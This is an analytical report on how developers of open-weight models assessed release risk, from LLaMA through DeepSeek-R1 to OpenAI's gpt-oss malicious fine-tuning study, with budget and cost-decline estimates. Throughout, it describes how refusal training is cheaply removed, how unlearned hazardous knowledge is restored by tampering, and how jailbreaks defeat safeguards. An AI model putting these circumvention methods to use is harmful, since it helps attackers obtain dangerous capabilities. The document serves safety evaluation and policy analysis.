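Tse and colleagues also suggest watching for abuse on comparable hosted models to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. Developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral can do this because they run hosted services as well as publishing weights. But hosted traffic probably underrepresents the most serious misuse, because people who expect a host to ban them have the strongest reason to run their own copy. Hosted traffic also covers few stripped models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models.

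Incident reports can reveal misuse of private copies only if someone notices the harm, connects it to a particular model and reports it. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. WYSU describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The account doesn't name the model, so developers can't tell from it whether their weights were involved.

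10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. These findings show what the programmers intended, but not how many people ran the applications or whether anyone was harmed.

### How far "cannot see" is true

The developer of an open-weight model can count many of its public derivatives, download them, test a sample and read what their makers say about them. It can find out what these models can do and which requests they refuse, though it can't see the conversations people have with them. According to WYSU, the companies behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used", which is too strong for public derivatives.

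Some deployments of open models fall between public and private because outsiders can detect them over the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 machines in 130 countries running open models in this way. Nearly half let the model use tools, for example to execute code. Most ran the same handful of models. A scan like this provides some evidence of how people deploy models on their own machines, but it misses every machine that is offline or behind a firewall.

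Nobody has a list of private copies, so nobody can draw a random sample of them or say what share of all derivatives are public. The most dangerous derivatives may also be the least likely to be published, since someone who trained a model for a serious attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

Even evidence from public derivatives comes too late to inform the decision to release. OpenAI could not test the hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss before it published the weights, because they did not exist yet. Testing them now could still help warn defenders and improve the safety case for the next model.

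## Testing only the released version: from LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1

Until mid-2025, developers generally decided whether to publish a model by testing only the version they planned to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this a key flaw. It points out that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker could train the refusals away.

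### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. LLaMA was a base model, so it continued whatever text a user gave it and had no training to refuse anything. Meta tested it for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness.

Meta's main safeguard for LLaMA was controlling who received the weights. Researchers had to apply, Meta decided case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Meta also told users not to build applications on LLaMA without first assessing and reducing the risks themselves.

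Meta knew that modified versions of LLaMA could be more capable, because its paper showed that a little fine-tuning on instructions raised the largest model's score on a broad knowledge test from 63.4% to 68.9%. But the paper's tests for harm covered only the original models.

The restriction lasted about a week. In early March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get a copy. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

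Later that month a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as a commercial chatbot did. The group soon took its public demonstration offline, partly because its content filters were inadequate. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Meta how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. They noted that LLaMA wrote a message pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, while ChatGPT refused.

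### Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta stopped choosing recipients individually and let almost anyone who accepted the licence download Llama 2. All but the very largest companies could use it commercially. The safety argument now relied mostly on the chat versions, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. More than 350 people tried to provoke bad answers from them, and human raters judged the answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Meta held back one of the four sizes, with 34 billion weights, because it hadn't had time to attack that model thoroughly enough.

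Meta's paper acknowledged that people might ask its models about bioterrorism or cybercrime, but said that training had steered the models away from these topics and reduced any ability they had to help. The chat versions did avoid these topics as released, but the claim about reduced ability is doubtful because refusal training seems to leave a model's knowledge in place.

Meta also published the base versions of Llama 2, which had no refusal training, and advised developers to add substantial safety training before deploying them. Someone who wanted a Llama 2 that didn't refuse could therefore start from the base version. Within three months, two research groups showed that they could also cheaply remove the chat version's refusals.

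At an MIT event that autumn, Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked participants to pose as attackers seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary Llama 2 refused most of their requests. A version with its safeguards removed gave some of them nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. The exercise showed that removing the safeguards changed the answers. It did not show that Llama 2 made an attack easier, because there was no comparison group using only a search engine.

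### Gemma

Google was more candid about modification when it released the first Gemma models in February 2024. It acknowledged in its report that the release was irreversible and that it couldn't prevent bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, despite the terms of use. It also said that open weights lacked the filters it could put around a hosted model.

Google filtered the training data, ran standard tests for toxicity and bias, and had staff attack the models. It also compared the models' answers with a competitor's on about 400 safety prompts. The model card listed tests for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Google described the results as acceptable but gave no scores for them.

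Google admitted that others could undo the safeguards, but it still expected Gemma to have a "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" because the models had only 2 billion and 7 billion weights and larger ones were already available. That was plausible for such small models, but the public evidence mostly concerned toxicity and bias, which have little to do with whether a modified Gemma would be more dangerous than modified versions of its larger competitors.

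### Llama 3 and its uplift studies

Meta's report on Llama 3, published in July 2024 with a model of 405 billion weights, included two uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

In the cybersecurity study, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly. Everyone did the challenge without Llama 3 first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second result.

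The other study gave teams of two people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They found no significant benefit from the model. Meta concluded that release posed a low risk of increasing such attacks.

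These studies make Wallace and colleagues' criticism slightly unfair to Llama 3, because Meta had measured what people could achieve as well as what the model refused. But the main point of the criticism still holds, because nobody in the studies used a version of Llama 3 that an attacker had specially trained for the task. A study with few participants can also miss a modest effect.

Meta told developers to use Llama 3 as part of a larger system with its own safeguards, and supplied Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers. The same month, Palisade Research, a safety organisation, reported removing the safety training from two smaller Llama 3 models on a single graphics processor. This took one minute for the 8-billion-weight model and thirty minutes for the 70-billion-weight model.

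### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta had justified each release separately until February 2025, when it adopted general rules for its most advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) sorted them into three risk levels using threat scenarios, such as a small group with little training succeeding at complex biological work. A model that significantly helped someone carry out a scenario was high risk, and Meta would not release it. A model was critical if the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. Meta could release anything below high risk, and said it intended to keep releasing models openly.

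The framework was an improvement because it focused on what the model could do rather than whether it refused. It also required testers to give the model the tools an attacker might add, but it did not require them to fine-tune it as an attacker might.

The framework also allowed Meta to lower a model's risk level through safeguards such as fine-tuning and filters against misuse. These can work on a hosted service, but not against users who have the weights. It described attacks to test whether safeguards would hold, but only for models that Meta was not considering for external release.

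Two months later Meta released Llama 4. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published no assessment of the new models against the framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the weights with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed distillation and released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. The R1 paper described some training for harmlessness but contained no dedicated safety evaluation.

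Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco used automated attacks to test it with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none of them. In February the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. This showed how quickly another company could change what R1 refused to discuss, although Perplexity wasn't trying to make a dangerous model.

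DeepSeek published a safety evaluation in September 2025, when a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature*. The company acknowledged that attackers could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections. Based on tests in many languages, including attempts to evade refusals, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated the model higher when combined with the risk controls DeepSeek used on its own service, and advised others who offered R1 to add similar controls.

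This evaluation came eight months after the weights were released, so it could not have informed the decision to release them. It also didn't measure what R1 could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

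### The argument these releases shared

From Llama 2 onwards, developers relied to varying degrees on the same argument, that release is responsible because the released model refuses most harmful requests and the people who build on it receive guidance, licence terms and filters.

The first premise was reasonably well supported for Llama 2's chat versions and poorly supported for R1. But even a perfect refusal score for the model the developer tested wouldn't show how a copy behaves after a user has trained it not to refuse.

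Guidance and filters help people who want to behave responsibly. A company building a customer service assistant has good reason to install Llama Guard, because a harmful answer would embarrass the company, but someone planning a fraud will leave the filter out. Licence terms have a similar weakness, and Meta's ban on military use allegedly failed to stop users in China.

So the argument needs another premise. One possibility is that people will use the model roughly as released. This is true of many users, so the argument addresses accidental harm fairly well, although ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. It is false of deliberate attackers. The other possibility is that the model couldn't help much with anything catastrophic even without safeguards. This would justify release, but a refusal test provides no evidence for it, because a developer could report the same refusal rate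 every year while the underlying model became steadily more dangerous.

### The case for releasing them anyway

The developers' best reply is that the early models were too weak for refusals to matter much. If LLaMA without safeguards couldn't seriously help an attacker, Meta didn't need to prove that the safeguards would last. Google used a version of this reasoning for Gemma, and Meta's uplift studies gave it some experimental support.

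Later evidence also supports the reply. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and it generally scored below a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its High threshold. LLaMA, Llama 2 and the first Gemma models were much weaker than gpt-oss, so modified versions of them would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold too. This is weaker evidence about fraud, harassment and other harms that don't require an especially capable model.

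Openness also had large benefits. Much of the research on how easily safety training can be removed required Llama's weights, as did Alpaca and the many projects that followed it. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that public scrutiny would make open models safer, and that well-resourced institutions with similar models could keep less powerful bad actors in check. Özcan and colleagues agree that open weights probably bring economic benefits, but find few studies that measure them directly.

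The early releases were probably acceptable on catastrophic risk because the models were weak, which is a better reason than the refusal scores that developers emphasised. But this reason stops applying as models improve. DeepSeek warned that better reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable, which suggests that by 2025 developers could no longer assume their models were too weak to pose a catastrophic risk.

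### Meta's policy in late 2026

Meta no longer treats open release as the default for its best models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and a private preview for selected developers. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* contrasts this limited release with the downloadable Llama models.

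Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* had replaced the 2025 policy the day before that launch. The measures at each level changed as follows.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The new rules are looser in that Meta can now deploy a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, but they are stricter about what counts as high or critical risk. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas the old critical level applied only if the scenario could not happen without the model.

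The most important change for open-weight models is in testing. Meta now commits to training a model in the relevant dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Its safeguard tests for such a model must also account for adversaries who can train it further. Under a strict reading of these rules, Meta could publish a high-risk model only if its safeguards could survive fine-tuning.

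Some of the framework's examples suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. One criterion for biological risk requires the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a standard test and at least 40% under typical attacks. Meta may demand more where the risk is greater, but even a high refusal rate poorly predicts how modified copies will behave.

Meta's safety conclusions also depend on how a model is released. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) judged the closed model to be within safe margins "given its deployment context", and attributed its refusals partly to safeguards in the surrounding system. That judgement doesn't automatically apply to the weights, and the framework requires Meta to update its published risk report promptly when a closed model becomes open.

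In practice, Meta now decides model by model whether to publish weights. In August Zuckerberg renewed the case for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*, calling balance of power "the foundation of safety". Meta released a new open-weight model that month (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). It also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, however, Meta would not say whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

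Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the promised weights in October. Meta had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement emphasised strong safeguards and did not mention the results of training the model to be dangerous. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon, but people could download and modify the model immediately.

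## Arguing that no derivative could be dangerous enough

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train the model in dangerous subjects, as Meta's 2026 framework now requires. It can then argue for release on the grounds that no derivative made within a stated budget would reach a capability threshold. This ceiling claim does not rely on the model's refusals.

Let M be the released model and t any way of modifying it, such as a fine-tune, a merge or a chain of several steps. The derivative is then t(M), and C(t(M)) is its level of dangerous capability. The developer claims that

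C(t(M)) < T for every t with cost(t) ≤ B

where T is the threshold and B is the budget. The difficult word is "every". One affordable modification that reaches T refutes the claim, however many others fall short.

### What a test can show

A developer can't try every modification, so it tries some, measures each derivative and takes the highest score. Suppose the threshold is 60 on a 100-point test, and the developer's best three attempts score 41, 48 and 52. The true maximum is then at least 52, but it could be 53 or 75. The attempts give only this lower bound, while the ceiling claim needs an upper bound, a number that the maximum can't exceed. More scores below 60 wouldn't prove the claim, though a single score of 61 would disprove it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made the same point about AI tests in general when he said "They cannot show that it is safe" to the Canadian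 House of Commons in February 2026.

The developer can treat 52 as a ceiling only by assuming that its testers did at least as well as any attacker with budget B would. If they did, no such attacker can score above 52, and the claim holds. But the assumption is about people's skill, data and patience, and the scores provide no evidence for it. A large developer can make a decent case for it, since it knows its own model and has more computing power than almost anyone who might attack it, but a small company that had two engineers test the model for a week can't.

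Weak testing, such as trying only prompts, can greatly underestimate how dangerous a model's derivatives could be. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge. One of the most successful versions scored 26% on a four-option test, about the same as guessing. The best of five prompt-only attacks raised its score to 28%, while the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

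### What "upper bound" means here

Tse and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that tests that tamper with the model provide "tighter upper bounds", a phrase that is easy to misread.

Che and colleagues tested attacks on 65 versions of the model. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them, and at least as well as a separate prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private on 60. Fine-tuning results therefore usually overestimate what someone could achieve with prompts alone, and Che and colleagues reasonably call them "conservative estimates".

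So it is the success of prompt attacks that has something like an upper bound, and this is only a pattern observed in versions of one small model. The pattern didn't hold in a related experiment on refusals. When the researchers used a stronger commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, tampering no longer tended to beat it.

None of this limits what a more skilled fine-tuner could achieve, which is what matters once the weights are public. A tampering test still gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a derivative could be, though a much more useful one than a prompt test.

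### The gap that refusals hide

The least a developer can do is remove the refusals and measure again. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this for Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They scored each model by

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

where compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and accuracy is its score on a separate test of related knowledge. The gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards were hiding.

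For Llama 3, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. At those rates, the largest model's score (accuracy times compliance) would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81, and the smallest model's from about 0.03 to 0.52.

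With safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger with size, although the larger models contained far more knowledge.

Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning usually made the models 10 to 30 percentage points worse at answering harmless trivia questions, while a method that edits the weights directly left their answers about as good as before. A developer who tried only fine-tuning might mistake the damage it caused for a limit on the model's abilities.

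Removing refusals reveals only what a model can already do. The ceiling claim also has to cover people who teach it something new.

### Whose budget counts

Choosing B means deciding which attackers to worry about. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users who rely on tools others have published, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's.

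*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The bands for money are based on the costs of past attacks, in 2026 dollars.

| Money available | Past case in this band | What it could buy in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | The 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms, at most about $75 | A subscription to a commercial model |
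| $1,000 to $50,000 | An attempted train bombing in Germany in 2006 | Heavy use of a hosted model |
| $50,000 to $1 million | The 11 September attacks, about $900,000 | Hardware for fine-tuning an open-weight model |
| $1 million to $10 million | The Conti group's ransomware campaigns | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning |
| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million | Training a leading model from scratch |

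An attacker's budget alone is a poor guide to what they can do. One of Zhang's hypothetical attackers is a radicalised graduate researcher who has less than $1,000 but has training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and several months. Another is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, little knowledge of its target and about a week.

Developers' policies are often too vague to determine what B should be. Zhang reviewed twelve companies' policies. The coding company Magic was unusually specific, describing the attacker as a talented undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others refer to "well-resourced" actors without giving a figure. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have largely not described the attackers they have in mind.

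The budget also has to include the cost of running the model. According to Zhang, the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can generate more text while working. Earlier tests that allowed only a little text had therefore underestimated what an attacker could do.

B should be the budget of the most capable actor who might publish a dangerous derivative, rather than the amount that people who cause harm usually spend. Nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in Western Europe that Zhang cites cost less than $50,000. But once a professional team has spent $500,000 on a dangerous derivative and published it, someone with $50 can download it.

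Developers can reply that the richest attackers are unlikely to publish their modified models. A government that had built a model to help design weapons, for example, would probably keep it secret. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which keeps some amateurs from running them even when someone else has done the difficult work of modifying them.

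This is a good reason not to set B at a major state's budget, but it doesn't justify setting it as low as an amateur's. A company can publish a capable derivative for ordinary commercial reasons, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, and a private derivative can leak, as LLaMA did. A professional team's budget seems like the lowest reasonable choice.

### Methods nobody tried

Even with the right budget, testers may choose the wrong attacks, and a defence that withstands one attack can fail against another. Casper and colleagues observe that research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning, although merging, quantization, distillation and pruning (deleting some of the weights) can also make a model less safe. Fine-tuning alone has endless variations in data, training length and settings, and researchers don't yet know which ones testers can safely skip.

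Combining methods makes the problem worse. With ten kinds of modification, an attacker who applies three different ones in a row has 720 possible sequences to choose from, before adjusting any settings. The attacker needs only one that works, and developers cannot realistically test them all.

The best reply is that attacks resemble each other, so a tester might learn a lot about the others by trying a small, varied set. Che and colleagues found some support for this when they compared how well 11 attacks worked on their 65 models. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation.

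However, all those attacks tried to recover knowledge that one small model had learned to suppress. The result provides little evidence about attackers who give a model new skills or connect it to tools, which are the cases where a ceiling claim is most likely to fail. The fine-tuning attacks also varied considerably, so a tester who ran only one would have learned less than the 89% suggests.

Most developers do too little testing to face the choice of which attacks to leave out. The UK AI Security Institute calls testing a model's worst-case abilities after hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating such models and checks 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and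 most met none.

### Scores that stand in for harm

The C in the ceiling claim stands for dangerous capability, but testers measure a proxy that is easier to test. Dombrowski and colleagues took their knowledge scores from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. They would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, but they knew of no such collection, and publishing one could help attackers.

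Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their substitute measure may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. It could also understate the danger, because a multiple-choice test leaves out the follow-up questions a person planning an attack would ask and the help they would want when something went wrong.

Different tests of the same subject can also disagree. Che and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between their biology scores and scores on a separate test from the UK AI Security Institute, so either score accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the other. How much tampering raised a model's score on the first test also poorly predicted its performance on the second. An upper limit on modified models' scores on one test may therefore not limit their scores on another, let alone the real harm they could cause.

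Still, an easy test may be enough for weak models. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through difficult laboratory work.

This reply becomes weaker as models improve. A high score on an easy test doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, but it no longer helps show that the model is safe. Developers then need harder tests, including experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Zhang reports that even after extensive testing, the company couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

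### Whether the threshold is low enough

Even a true ceiling claim doesn't justify release if the threshold T is too high. Tse and colleagues want T to be lower for open weights than for hosted models, and to depend on how much harm society can absorb. For example, a model with some knowledge of biology is less dangerous if laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check every order. The same weights could therefore be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another, which is awkward because people everywhere can download and keep them.

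They recommend an overall judgement and give no formula for how much lower the threshold should be, so a developer who wants to publish can easily choose a small margin.

One answer is to require a safety margin m, so that the developer must show

C(t(M)) < T − m

Che and colleagues point out that engineers similarly design buildings to hold several times the load they expect. In the earlier example, the testers' best score was 52 and the threshold was 60, so the claim would pass with any margin below 8 points. That is small compared with the 38-point gap between the results of prompts and tampering on the same version of Llama 3. A developer could choose the margin m by having several independent teams attack the model and seeing how far apart their best scores are. This would give some idea of how much a better attacker might add, though the best score would still be only a lower bound.

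### How long a ceiling lasts

Suppose a developer's estimates are all correct on the day of release. Reaching T would cost $10 million, and the most capable actor likely to publish a derivative has $1 million, so the ceiling holds with a tenfold margin.

Training then becomes cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so that the same capability needs about a sixth as much computation. If the attacker's costs fall at that rate, the price after s years is $10 million divided by 6ˢ. It reaches $1 million when 6ˢ = 10:

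s = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

The ceiling fails after about 15 months, although nobody has changed the released weights or increased the attacker's budget.

Slower progress doesn't help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold yearly progress in algorithms, plus 1.3-fold yearly growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. Together these cut costs by a factor of 3.9 a year, so the ceiling lasts about 20 months. For it to last five years, reaching T would have to cost about $900 million on the day of release at this rate, or about $7.8 billion at the sixfold rate.

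The example assumes that computing power is the attacker's main expense. If the main obstacle is getting unpublished laboratory results or finding a specialist willing to help, cheaper training won't remove it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting the data is a serious obstacle. The efficiency estimates also come from training models in general, and the cost of fine-tuning for one dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

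The ceiling could also fail sooner if the attacker raises more money or uses a newer model to write the missing training data. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving each year by about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, an attacker who waited 15 months would have a considerably better model to help.

A developer can at least publish its estimates of the cost and the budget, so that defenders know roughly how long they have. It can also argue that newer models will have made an old model irrelevant by the time the old model's ceiling fails. This argument may well be correct, but it is about marginal risk, and it could justify the release even if the ceiling had been wrong from the start.

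## The gpt-oss test: a developer trains its own model to be dangerous

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to support a ceiling claim when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, the company trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning.

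OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give people much that existing open-weight models did not already offer.

The framework has a third High threshold, for speeding up AI research. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on this ability with and without its refusals, but did not train it to do better. The model was far below the threshold, and Wallace and colleagues thought a little extra training was unlikely to raise it that far.

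### The imagined attacker and the two kinds of training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of seven figures in US dollars, which is the second-highest band on Zhang's scale. They assumed this attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The budget is large for a model of this size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, so even $1 million would buy additional computation equal to nearly a quarter of the original training. However, the budget is what OpenAI imagined an attacker having, and OpenAI left detailed cost estimates for later.

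The first kind of training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions.

The second kind added skill. OpenAI trained one version to search the web more effectively and to answer specialist biology questions, including ones about mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into mock systems. OpenAI trained both with the reinforcement learning software behind its own reasoning models, which rewards a model for successful answers and is better than what most attackers have.

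OpenAI kept the dangerous versions private and described its methods only in outline. This gives attackers less help, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from rerunning the tests on the same weights.

### Biology scores rose, mostly to just below o3

OpenAI's main comparison was with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. It used a version without refusals to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. It also tested three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

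The table gives approximate percentage scores from the charts Wallace and colleagues published. The "fully trained" version had no refusals, could browse the web and had the extra biology training. OpenAI calculated the expert scores differently across tests, so they are only rough markers.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Fully trained | Best open-weight rival | o3 | Human experts |
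|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 68 | 67 | 76 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0 | 63 | 72 | 77 | 72 | 20 |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 27 | 23 | 28 | 24 | 39 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 23 | 24 | 26 | 18 | 32 | 36 |

Removing refusals raised scores by far the most. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to write them, while the version without refusals scored about three times as high as the experts. Web browsing then added about eight points on practical knowledge. The specialist biology training added less than five points to any score on top of that. Perhaps further training could not improve gpt-oss much, or perhaps OpenAI's data were too limited. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was small and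 covered only some of the relevant skills.

The fully trained model and o3 were nearly level on the first two tests. On practical knowledge, the paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, while the model card puts o3 ahead. The clear gap was in finding errors in laboratory procedures, where o3 beat gpt-oss and human experts beat both. A novice would plausibly most need help with this kind of troubleshooting, so it is reasonable to give the practical-knowledge and error-finding tests extra weight.

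SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the fully trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and attacked the model by hand. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

To limit what gpt-oss knew, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material, especially about biological weapons, out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well on biology.

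Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut brought no easy safety gain, and suggest that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data. The second inference is shaky because the comparison is between two different models, and the remaining half of the dataset may cover most of the same facts. They also say that putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out might raise the model's scores.

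### Cybersecurity barely moved

The cybersecurity training raised the model's score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error. The trained model scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to link several steps to carry out a whole attack. Every model scored 0% when working unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded when OpenAI supplied a rough plan, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

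Wallace and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the small gain. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either, since the trained model didn't use it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work independently.

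They tried other ways of getting more out of the model, including training it on successful solutions from a stronger one, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could achieve simply by trying again, using the formula

share solved after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for repeated attempts often failing in the same way. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts because nobody would notice the failures, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

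### The two conclusions and their stated limits

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. The margin was comfortable in cybersecurity because OpenAI judged o3 itself to be well below High. It was much thinner in biology, where o3 was close to the threshold and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its newer closed systems, as High.

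OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might add a small amount of new capability. In the ICLR 2026 version of their abstract, they write that they believe the net new harm from the release "is limited".

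The researchers acknowledge three weaknesses in the study. The cybersecurity data contained no real flaws that were unknown to defenders. The model worked with basic tools, although earlier research had found that software that divides a task among several copies of a model can improve results. The researchers mostly added a limited amount of reinforcement learning to a finished model, without retraining it on large amounts of new text. A better-equipped attacker could improve on all three, so the scores are a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

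Other limitations could bias the result in either direction. Most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and some scores had margins of error of several points. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could together bring open-weight models to High, even if each release adds little.

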